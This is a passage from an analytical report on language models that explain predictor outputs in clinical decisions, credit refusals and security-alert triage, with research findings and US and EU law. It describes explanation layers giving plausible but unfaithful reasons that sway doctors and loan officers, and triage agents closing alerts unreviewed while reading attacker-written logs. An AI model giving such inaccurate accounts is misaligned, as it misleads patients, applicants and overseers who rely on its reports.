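Both uses matter for real authority. A doctor who consults GutGPT to confirm an existing view should be somewhat protected against a misleading text. But confirmation can also entrench an error, as it did for the trivia players. In a borderline decision, the score is least informative and the wording can influence the outcome most. For example, the man with black stools is two points above the cut-off, so GutGPT's label "not very low risk" would give a doctor very little help with his case. The doctor would have to rely mostly on the guideline text and the language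 model's summary of it.

The trial was designed to study usability, trust and patterns of interaction, and these findings do not establish whether the chat interface changed what doctors did for their patients. A trial with the same two groups could test for substitution by counting, for example, how many endoscopies each group requested for patients with the same score.

### When step-by-step reasons help radiologists

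Two more experiments tested how doctors respond to text from a language model that also supplied the answer. Both show which features of a text lead doctors to accept or reject it, although neither involves one model explaining another's output.

The larger study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second kind ranked five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third reasoned step by step towards one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan.

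Step-by-step reasons from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the standard output. The standard output and the ranked list were not significantly better than no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who read step-by-step reasons followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the standard output, a brief answer, followed it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The step-by-step reasons therefore did not make radiologists better at rejecting errors. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice much more often, 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because the list looks complete and discourages readers from thinking of a sixth.

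Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 itself. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% with the standard prompt, so the groups received advice of different quality. A statistical adjustment for this left the step-by-step group ahead. But in the cases where every version was right, or every version was wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the standard output, and the explanation's effect was no longer significant. (Restricting the comparison in this way also removes the cases where the format could matter most.)

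The radiologists also may not have checked the reasoning closely. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was flawed, slightly more often than when it was sound.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations are a common remedy for unreliable text because doctors can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with CORA, which retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and uses them to answer multiple-choice questions. In the experiment with doctors, the language model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers.

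Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no control group that reconsidered without seeing CORA's output, so reconsidering alone may account for some of the gain.

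The next table covers the decisions where CORA could have changed the outcome, and shows how often the physicians went over to its answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong at first | CORA wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

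When physicians saw no support for an answer, they were about four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The two rates were much closer when they thought they saw support. Physicians seem to have partly relied on the passages instead of judging the answer themselves.

On average, it still made sense to follow a well-supported answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found support, compared with 65.8% where they found none. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would also act on evidence that good. But an error is harder to catch when it comes with citations that seem to support it, because a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

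The 65% figure rests on only 23 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already convinced by the answer may have been more likely to judge that the passages supported it, so that judgment could be a result of changing their minds as well as a cause. The researchers tried to prevent this by reminding physicians to rate the passages whether or not they agreed with the answer. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

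### The American test of independent review

American law gives developers a reason to show doctors why software recommends something. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from most oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
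2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

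The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dates from January 2026 and replaced a 2022 version. To meet the fourth condition, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, the data used to develop and test it, and its limits. The FDA considers urgent decisions a poor fit for the exemption because a clinician may have no time to review anything. The guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

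Several of the systems above would fail before anyone reached the fourth condition. The skin classifiers analyse medical images, as does GPT-4 when it reads scans. The exemption also covers only advice to professionals, so it would not apply to a tool that explained moles to the public. The strongest evidence that explanations mislead people therefore comes from a setting where the exemption is unavailable. GutGPT works from health records, but deciding whether to send home a bleeding patient is probably too urgent. The heart failure pipeline comes closer, since its users are clinicians planning care over months. So does CORA, which answers written questions and shows its sources. (An exemption from the device rules would not settle who is liable for bad advice, a question that the American Medical Association's liability framework takes up.)

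### When the explanation layer writes the basis

The fourth condition seems to assume that the recommendation and its basis can be told apart. In a stacked pipeline, the language model may write both in the same paragraph.

Suppose the hospital's system advises the doctor to admit the man with black stools. The recommendation follows from his score and the cut-off, and the score rests on the predictor's three inputs, the patients it learned from and its record at hospitals like this one. The first of the three accurate texts instead gives medical reasons: the haemoglobin suggests blood loss, and blood pressure often stays normal until late in a bleed. The doctor can check these reasons against her training and will find them sound, but she would find the second text's reasons for sending him home equally sound, and the predictor used neither argument.

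The relaxed treatment of single recommendations makes this harder to notice. Each of the three texts ends with one course of action, and none of them shows that the same facts could support the other two. If the developer relied on the language model to determine that only one option was appropriate, the model would also be deciding whether the doctor needed to see alternatives.

Doctors have always worked from summaries in which someone else selected the facts, as in a referral letter, or the studies, as in a textbook. But a textbook passage is the same for every patient, and other experts can read it before anyone relies on it. The explanation layer writes a new paragraph each time, so nobody has checked that paragraph before the doctor reads it. The heart failure pipeline goes further because its first agent writes an account of the prediction's reliability for each patient, which is close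 to the information the FDA recommends that developers supply, and the prompts can pass one agent's text to another.

Citations do not fully solve the problem, because the system also chooses which passages to show. CORA's display gives a doctor much more to review than a bare answer, which would presumably help a developer argue that the software meets the fourth condition. But in 23 cases, the physician had the right answer, CORA had a wrong one, and a passage seemed to support CORA. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of those cases. The condition concerns what the software enables and what its developer intends, so a product could satisfy it even if few doctors caught its errors.

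A stricter reading would count everything the language model writes as part of the recommendation. The basis for the recommendation would then have to come from elsewhere: the patient's readings, the attributions, the cut-off, the predictor's record at other hospitals, and guideline passages selected by a fixed rule. For the man with black stools, a doctor could use that material to find out that "he has already lost a significant amount of blood" was the language model's inference and did not contribute to the score. GutGPT's dashboard already shows some of this information, but some users had trouble with its graphs, the kind of trouble that led developers to use prose.

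## Credit decisions

A lender can use a stacked pipeline much as a hospital does, but two people often read the pipeline's text. A loan officer reads it before deciding, and a refused applicant may receive a version of it as the reason for the refusal. Persuasive text may sway the officer, but the applicant needs a true explanation and often has a legal right to one.

### From default score to refusal letter

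An invented applicant asks for a personal loan of $12,000. The lender's predictor puts her risk of default at 0.19, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.15. The base value is 0.10, and SHAP attributes the rest as follows:

| Input | Her value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 82% | +0.05 |
| Credit applications in the last six months | 6 | +0.04 |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | +0.02 |
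| Annual income | $61,000 | −0.02 |

A program picks the inputs that raised the applicant's risk most and converts each into a reason code, a standard phrase such as "too many recent applications for credit". Lenders used these codes long before language models existed. In a stacked pipeline, the explanation layer turns the codes or the table into a paragraph for the officer, a letter for the applicant, or both.

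The applicant's income gets no reason code because it lowered her risk. A refusal letter should contain only factors that counted against the applicant, so a sign error can present a factor in her favour as a reason for refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that most sign errors in their texts turned favourable factors into unfavourable ones.

In *Bridging AI and Ethics*, Simonae, Marcon and Casanova built such a pipeline for people refused credit by retailers. Their predictor is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, explain each refusal (LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictor's behaviour near the case). The language model is then prompted to merge the two sets of results, put them in plain language, and advise the customer on how to become eligible.

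The pipeline generates text only when the explanation of the individual case agrees with the predictor's general pattern. This safeguard should prevent some invented reasons, but it could also leave people without a text if the predictor refused them for an unusual reason, which they would find hardest to guess.

The advice is the riskiest part. The +0.05 for card use does not show how far the applicant's risk would fall if she paid off some of her debt. To find out, the lender has to change that input and run the predictor again. If the result at 30% card use were 0.13, the letter could accurately state that she would have passed at that level. A language model that has only the table could write the same sentence even if nobody had run the predictor again.

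Before the letter goes out, a loan officer may be able to make an exception. Here are two texts she might read:

> She is using most of her available credit and has applied for more credit six times in six months, which suggests she is short of money. Decline.

> She has a good income. High card use and several applications are common when people compare offers before a large purchase. A smaller loan is worth considering.

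Both texts fit the table, but they recommend different decisions. There is little direct evidence on how much such texts sway loan officers. In the XAIstories experiment, lay people who read a story agreed with the credit model no more often than those who saw a chart.

### Guessing at a credit model's reasons

An integrator may leave the attributions out of the prompt, perhaps because an outside supplier runs the predictor and provides only a score. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested how well language models could work out the predictor's reasons without attributions. They used 39,239 loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011, each with 24 inputs. They trained two predictors, XGBoost and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

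Three language models received the borrower's data and the predicted risk for each of 500 loans, and had to name the four inputs that mattered most. In some runs, the prompt also contained two worked examples, the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk. The table shows the average share of the four inputs that each language model got right.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
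|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would score 4/24, or about 0.167, on average. Without examples, Claude and Gemini scored much lower than that on the logistic regression, presumably because they kept naming inputs that usually matter in lending but had little weight in this predictor. None of the 2,994 usable answers given without examples contained all four correct inputs, compared with 21 of the 3,000 given with examples.

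These models are no longer the best available, but a stronger model would have the same problem. Two predictors can give a borrower the same score for different reasons, and the borrower's file does not show which reasons apply.

When the prompt included the predictor's own ranking, the only error across 3,000 outputs was a reference to delinquencies in the past "2 Months" instead of "2 Years". But the prompt told the language models to copy the list in order and write no prose. The lists also had no plus or minus signs, so a high-ranking input might have counted in the borrower's favour. Geng and colleagues treat the result as evidence that language models can preserve a ranking, but it doesn't show that they can write an accurate refusal letter.

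In two comparisons from late 2025, language models made the predictions themselves. The comparisons show how the factors a language model treats as important can differ from a conventional model's, though they do not directly test an explanation layer. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open language models with LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees, on about 396,000 LendingClub loans. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LightGBM scored 0.73 and the best language model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.67.

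The researchers then calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. All the models gave weight to the loan's grade, the borrower's income and the interest rate, but loan length was LightGBM's third most important input and had little effect on the language models' predictions. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered the language models'.

LightGBM's odd-looking pattern may have arisen because the loan's grade already accounted for most of the risk that the interest rate reflects. An explanation layer that relied on general knowledge would probably give a refused borrower the explanation that the high rate had counted against them, which most people would believe even though it would be false for this predictor.

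In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on predicting company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of securities licences. They prompted each model to label every input's effect as positive, negative or neutral, then compared the labels with SHAP values for the same model's predictions. The labels matched for 25% to 57% of inputs on average, depending on the model and prompt, while random labels would match for 33%. The language models' SHAP values agreed in direction with LightGBM's for 55% to 60% of inputs.

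Each task had only 12 to 20 inputs in the label comparison, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers suspect that the language models relied on the everyday meaning of input names such as "cash" and "profit", and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels in the prompt and restoring them afterwards. A lender could easily do this in a refusal letter, since its program already has a standard phrase for each input.

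### The American duty to give the actual reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons, and Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons. As the law firm Goodwin (2022) explains, the lender cannot just cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

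Suppose the explanation layer writes this letter to the invented applicant:

> Thank you for applying. We reviewed your finances and found that your current income would not comfortably support the repayments on a loan of this size. You are welcome to apply again if your income increases.

The letter is specific, polite and believable, but it is wrong about her income, which lowered her predicted risk. She might take a second job and apply again with the same card debt that led to the refusal. The automated check of the text against the table would catch this error because the letter gives income the wrong sign.

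The explanation "Your high card use shows that you are struggling to manage your debts" would be harder to catch. Card use was the main reason for the applicant's score, so a check of ranks, signs and values would pass the sentence. But the predictor has no output for whether she is struggling, and she could fairly object to that claim.

The commentary also requires a lender to disclose a principal reason, such as the age of an applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. This is a particular problem for language models. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave them tables with reversed signs, the models sometimes restored the common-sense direction. In a refusal letter, the same error would replace the actual reason with a more sensible one that had nothing to do with the decision.

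A letter that is faithful to the model can still give the wrong reasons if a loan officer was involved. Many lenders score applications first and have a person review those that pass. For such combined systems, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed.

Suppose the applicant had scored 0.14 and passed, but the officer had refused her after reading in the language model's explanation that she was probably short of money. The letter would have to give the factors the officer reviewed as the reasons for refusal. A letter that matched the SHAP table would be inaccurate. Even before anyone complains, the lender needs to know whether the score, the explanation or the officer's own reading of the file led to the refusal, so that it can write a correct letter.

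In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still owe applicants "specific and accurate" reasons (CFPB press release, 2022). The bureau withdrew the formal document, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

As of December 2026, lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawal did not repeal the act or Regulation B. It did remove an explicit federal statement that using a complicated model does not excuse lenders from this duty, which may make the duty harder to enforce. But the regulation contains no exception for complicated models, and its commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons.

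An accurate reason may also reveal a different legal problem. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. Correctly citing someone's rental history in a letter does not make it fair to use that history. PYMNTS also notes that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental record. A prompt containing only the input and its SHAP value would not give the explanation layer enough information to describe those rights.

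### When a score is already a decision

European law instead starts with whether a person made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

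In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a person whose loan application had been rejected asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would not have to explain its score, and the bank would be unable to because it did not know the method.

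SCHUFA concerned a number, but a similar argument could apply to an explanation layer:

1. An automated output can be a decision under Article 22 even if someone else formally grants or refuses the loan.
2. The explanation layer's text is an automated output that evaluates the borrower.
3. The loan officer draws strongly on that text.
4. The refusal significantly affects the borrower.
5. So producing the text is itself an automated decision.

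The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and a text that ends in "Decline" seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. There is little doubt that a refusal significantly affects the borrower, since the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Whether the text evaluates the borrower depends on the task the integrator has given the language model. Restating the predictor's score and the three main reasons adds no new evaluation. Writing "She is short of money" does, because it is a new judgment about her economic situation, and the GDPR's definition of profiling covers automated evaluations of a person's economic situation. A recommendation to decline her application would also be a new evaluation.

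The argument is weakest on whether the officer draws strongly on the text. The finding about German banks was essentially an agreement rate, which was adequate when the score was the only automated output. In a stacked pipeline, an agreement rate can't separate the influence of the score from that of the text. Among applicants with the same score, officers who refuse 90 in 100 whatever the text recommends are drawing on the score, while officers who refuse 90 in 100 after one text and 40 in 100 after another are drawing strongly on the text. Few lenders are likely to have run that comparison.

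When the text amplifies the score, neither output may be decisive alone. For example, officers might refuse half the applicants when they see only a high score, and nearly all of them when a text supports it. It would make sense to treat the score and the text as one automated output, because otherwise a lender could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between two models. The Court's concern about gaps in protection supports this reading, but its ruling does not settle the point.

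A lender that runs the whole pipeline itself could argue that no gap exists, because it has the score, the prompt and the text and also makes the formal decision. A refused borrower therefore knows whom to ask, which distinguishes the case from SCHUFA. But if the officer's signature meant that Article 22 did not apply, the borrower could lose the right to an explanation that comes with it. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they adopted before SCHUFA, taking the view that human involvement must be meaningful and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

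The argument probably succeeds when the text recommends refusal and officers almost always follow it. It fails when the text only restates the score, because the score would then be the relevant decision. Between these cases, the answer depends on how much the text influences officers, which lenders do not normally measure.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed and specify that the exception for contracts can apply even if a person could have made the decision. That would make automated lending easier to justify, but it would not settle what counts as drawing strongly on a score or a text. The existing Article 22 applies unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

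### What a European explanation must contain

Once Article 22 applies, the borrower can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

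By that standard, a raw SHAP table is probably inadequate for most borrowers. A readable explanation is also inadequate if it gives reasons other than the ones the pipeline applied. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell the invented applicant that her risk would have been 0.13 at 30% card use. The lender has to calculate that figure with the predictor, because the attributions do not contain it.

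If the officer used the explanation layer's text, that text was arguably part of the procedure actually applied, so the lender would need to keep the exact paragraph the officer read. A new explanation generated when the borrower complains could contain different reasons, and even a faithful account of the score would leave out what persuaded the officer.

Two newer rights apply whether or not the decision was solely automated. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can request human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. A lender therefore can't refuse an explanation by arguing that an officer made the final decision.

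Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant adverse decision based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the invented applicant, an adequate answer might be that a predictor put her risk at 19%, a language model recommended refusal because it inferred that she was short of money, and an officer accepted the recommendation.

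Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, applies only where EU law does not already provide that right, so it may add little in consumer lending. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not directly postpone Article 86, but it would delay the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, which leaves the article's practical effect before that date in doubt.

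### How much influence American states require

American states differ on where assisting a decision ends and making it begins. Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, defined an AI output as a "substantial factor" if it assisted in making a consequential decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The definition expressly included content and recommendations that someone used as a basis for the decision, so it would have covered an explanation layer's text even if a careful officer had the final say.

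California's privacy regulations have a narrower test. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

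The next table applies these tests, and the reasoning in SCHUFA, to a text that recommends refusing a loan.

| What the loan officer does | SCHUFA | Colorado, 2024 definition | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation with one click | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Studies the text and the file, and sometimes disagrees | Depends on how strongly she draws on the text | Covered | Probably not covered |
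| Decides from the file, then reads the text | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Most arguments are likely to arise over the middle row. California's test depends on the reviewer's knowledge and conduct, which a lender can document with records of training and of time spent on each case. But an officer who cannot tell which sentences came from the predictor and which the language model added may not know how to interpret the output, so her review might fail the test however long it took. Colorado's 2024 test depended more on how the text could affect the outcome, so it was closer to an intervention test.

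Colorado has since amended its law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its wording will determine which systems it covers, replacing the 2024 definition. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or new account, and let them correct mistakes. If the explanation layer also read the officer's notes or the applicant's emails, banks could have to disclose much more than the predictor's inputs.

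PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection. The rules could therefore matter for a text that recommends how to treat a borrower who is behind on payments, as well as for one that recommends refusing a loan.

California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisions. Those requirements cover lending, but the state's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including much of the data in an ordinary loan application.

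### Whether banks have to validate the text

Banks have long tested their credit models under guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. If the language model that explains a credit model's output also counted as a model under that guidance, a bank would have reason to test it in the same way.

Current federal guidance on model risk does not treat a language model that writes explanations as a "model". On 17 April 2026, three federal banking regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A default predictor clearly fits that definition, and a SHAP calculation probably does too. A language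 model that writes prose fits it poorly, and the guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI.

The guidance is also not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank could follow it closely and test the predictor thoroughly without ever examining the written explanation its officers read. The regulators announced in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

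The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, and covers its use in credit decisions. It applies more to generative systems, since the April guidance covers the others (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model-risk principles "may be instructive" for validating these systems, but that the framework creates no new requirements. Examiners can therefore ask how a bank tested its explanation layer, even though no rule requires the bank to test it.

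In its framework, the OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A bank might class its explanation layer as a drafting aid because it only writes text for staff. That label would be misleading if officers approve nearly everything the text recommends, because much of the agency would then have passed to the pipeline, and the bank should classify the system accordingly.

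Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many too small to be the main audience for the April guidance.

Morrison Foerster points out that using AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. If the letter wrongly blames the hypothetical applicant's income, the bank has given her a false reason, even if no guidance required it to validate the language model that wrote the letter.

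## Security operations

In a security operations centre (SOC), where a team watches an organisation's computers for attacks, a language model can close a case that no person has looked at. By contrast, a doctor signs a hospital admission and a loan officer signs a loan refusal, even if they have read little beyond the model's explanation.

### From detector to closed alert

The predictors in a security operations center (SOC) are detectors, programs that scan logins, emails, network traffic and running software and raise an alert when something looks suspicious. *CORTEX* (2025) describes companies that get tens of thousands of alerts a day, and cites research in which close to 99% of alerts were false positives, meaning there was no attack. Junior analysts triage the alerts, looking at each one briefly and either closing it or passing it to a more experienced colleague.

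Security operations centers have long used software to filter, rank and group alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) treats language models as a further stage that addresses analysts' limited attention, which the other stages leave unsolved.

Suppose a detector raises an alert because an employee's account logged in from Lisbon and, 40 minutes later, from Singapore. The explanation layer searches the logs and finds that the Singapore address belongs to a company server that staff use to connect remotely. It explains this in two sentences, labels the alert a false positive and closes it. This saves an analyst a few minutes if the verdict is right, but if it is wrong, an intruder has the account and the file contains a plausible reason not to investigate.

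Security operations are the clearest case of filtering, because the explanation layer determines which alerts a person sees. When it closes an alert, it overrules the detector without needing an analyst to agree. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. The explanation layer also reads logs and emails that may contain text written by an attacker.

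### A day with 10,000 alerts

In a hypothetical example, a SOC's detectors raise 10,000 alerts in one day, of which 50 are real attacks. The explanation layer closes 9,000 alerts and leaves the other 1,000 for the analysts.

| | Closed | Left for analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 2 | 48 |
| False positives | 8,998 | 952 |

The analysts' workload is now far more manageable. At five minutes per alert, about ten analysts can review 1,000 alerts in a day, while 10,000 would require more than 100 analysts. Nearly 5% of the alerts they see are real attacks, up from 0.5%.

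To check the closed alerts, a manager has an analyst reread 90 of them, picked at random. Each missed attack has a 90 in 9,000 chance of being in the sample, or 1%, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of the two is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^2 \approx 0.02$$

The check takes most of a shift and would find nothing on about 49 days out of 50. A clean result also proves very little, because even if the 9,000 closed alerts had included all 50 attacks, the check would have missed every one about 60% of the time. To learn its miss rate, the team would need to use a much larger or better-targeted sample, or plant test attacks.

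Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are so rare. A program that closed all 10,000 alerts would be right 99.5% of the time but would miss every attack. The explanation layer in the example is far more useful, even though it is right only about 90% of the time if leaving an alert open counts as calling it an attack.

### What three products may do unasked

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs automatically whenever a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it classifies the alert as a true positive. The customer chooses which alerts it handles. Microsoft has fully released it for emails that staff report as suspicious, and offers a preview version for some cloud and identity alerts.

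For each alert, the agent shows its verdict, the main evidence, a written explanation and a diagram of the steps it took. Analysts can change the verdict, and an audit log records the agent's actions. A person can therefore review any closed alert, but the process Microsoft describes doesn't require it. Microsoft lists daily activity, time to triage and computing capacity used as performance metrics, none of which would reveal a missed attack. Microsoft's *Security Copilot* reports that St. Luke's University Health Network saves nearly 200 hours a month because the agent handles thousands of false-positive phishing alerts, but this figure measures work avoided and wouldn't reveal a missed attack either.

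The agent described in Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* gives a verdict, a confidence level, a written summary and suggested next steps, on average within 60 seconds. Once a customer opts in, automatic investigation is on by default. The agent stops investigating if it initially assesses an alert as low-risk, so the alerts most likely to be closed may also get the least scrutiny.

The customer's playbook, a set of automated steps, determines whether a verdict closes the alert. The example playbook in Google's *Agentic Automation* closes an alert if the agent is highly confident that it is a false positive, and sends it to an analyst if the agent is less confident. A true positive leads to steps such as isolating the computer. Google promises that analysts keep "absolute control of critical, high-impact actions". Closing an alert doesn't seem to be such an action, but if the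 attack is real, it can have a greater impact than isolating a server, which is one.

CrowdStrike (2025) offers Charlotte AI Detection Triage, which gives each alert from a customer's computers a priority, a verdict and a recommended action. According to the press release, it also closes low-risk alerts within limits the customer sets. The company claims that the tool is more than 98% accurate and saves more than 40 hours of work a week. In the footnotes, CrowdStrike defines accuracy as agreement with its own experts and calculates the hours by multiplying the number of alerts by an estimated five minutes each.

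On the invented day, 98% agreement would still mean 200 disagreements, four times the number of attacks. The percentage does not show how many of those disagreements were attacks that the tool dismissed. Google also evaluates its agent by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google disclosed the number of alerts handled and the time saved, but no false-positive rates. None of these figures shows what share of real attacks each tool dismisses, which is what a buyer would mainly want to know.

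### What analysts ask a language model

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that vendors increasingly market autonomous tools for security operations centers, while researchers know little about how practitioners use them. The best record of what analysts want from a language model comes from a simpler tool.

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire typed into GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts could use it as they liked during live investigations. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about computer commands, often in the form "what does this do?" Another 22% were about writing or editing text. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for one, and those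 queries came from seven analysts.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves. This seems right for formal authority, and probably for much of the real authority too, because the analyst had already opened the alert and chose what to ask. GPT-4 had no connection to the company's internal systems, so it could not keep an alert from reaching an analyst.

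But the 4% measures only what analysts requested. GPT-4's answers about commands often also pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended what to do next. An analyst who asks only what a command does, and is told that it tries to log in without a password, has been given most of a verdict. The researchers did not systematically analyse the answers or measure whether they changed analysts' decisions.

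The analysts may also have had practical reasons not to ask for verdicts. GPT-4 had no information about their customers' networks, and company rules barred them from pasting in confidential data, so its opinion on whether an alert was serious would often have been of little use. Analysts might ask for verdicts more often if the tool had access to the logs. Still, these analysts rarely asked for verdicts, whereas the triage products give one on every alert before an analyst has chosen to ask anything.

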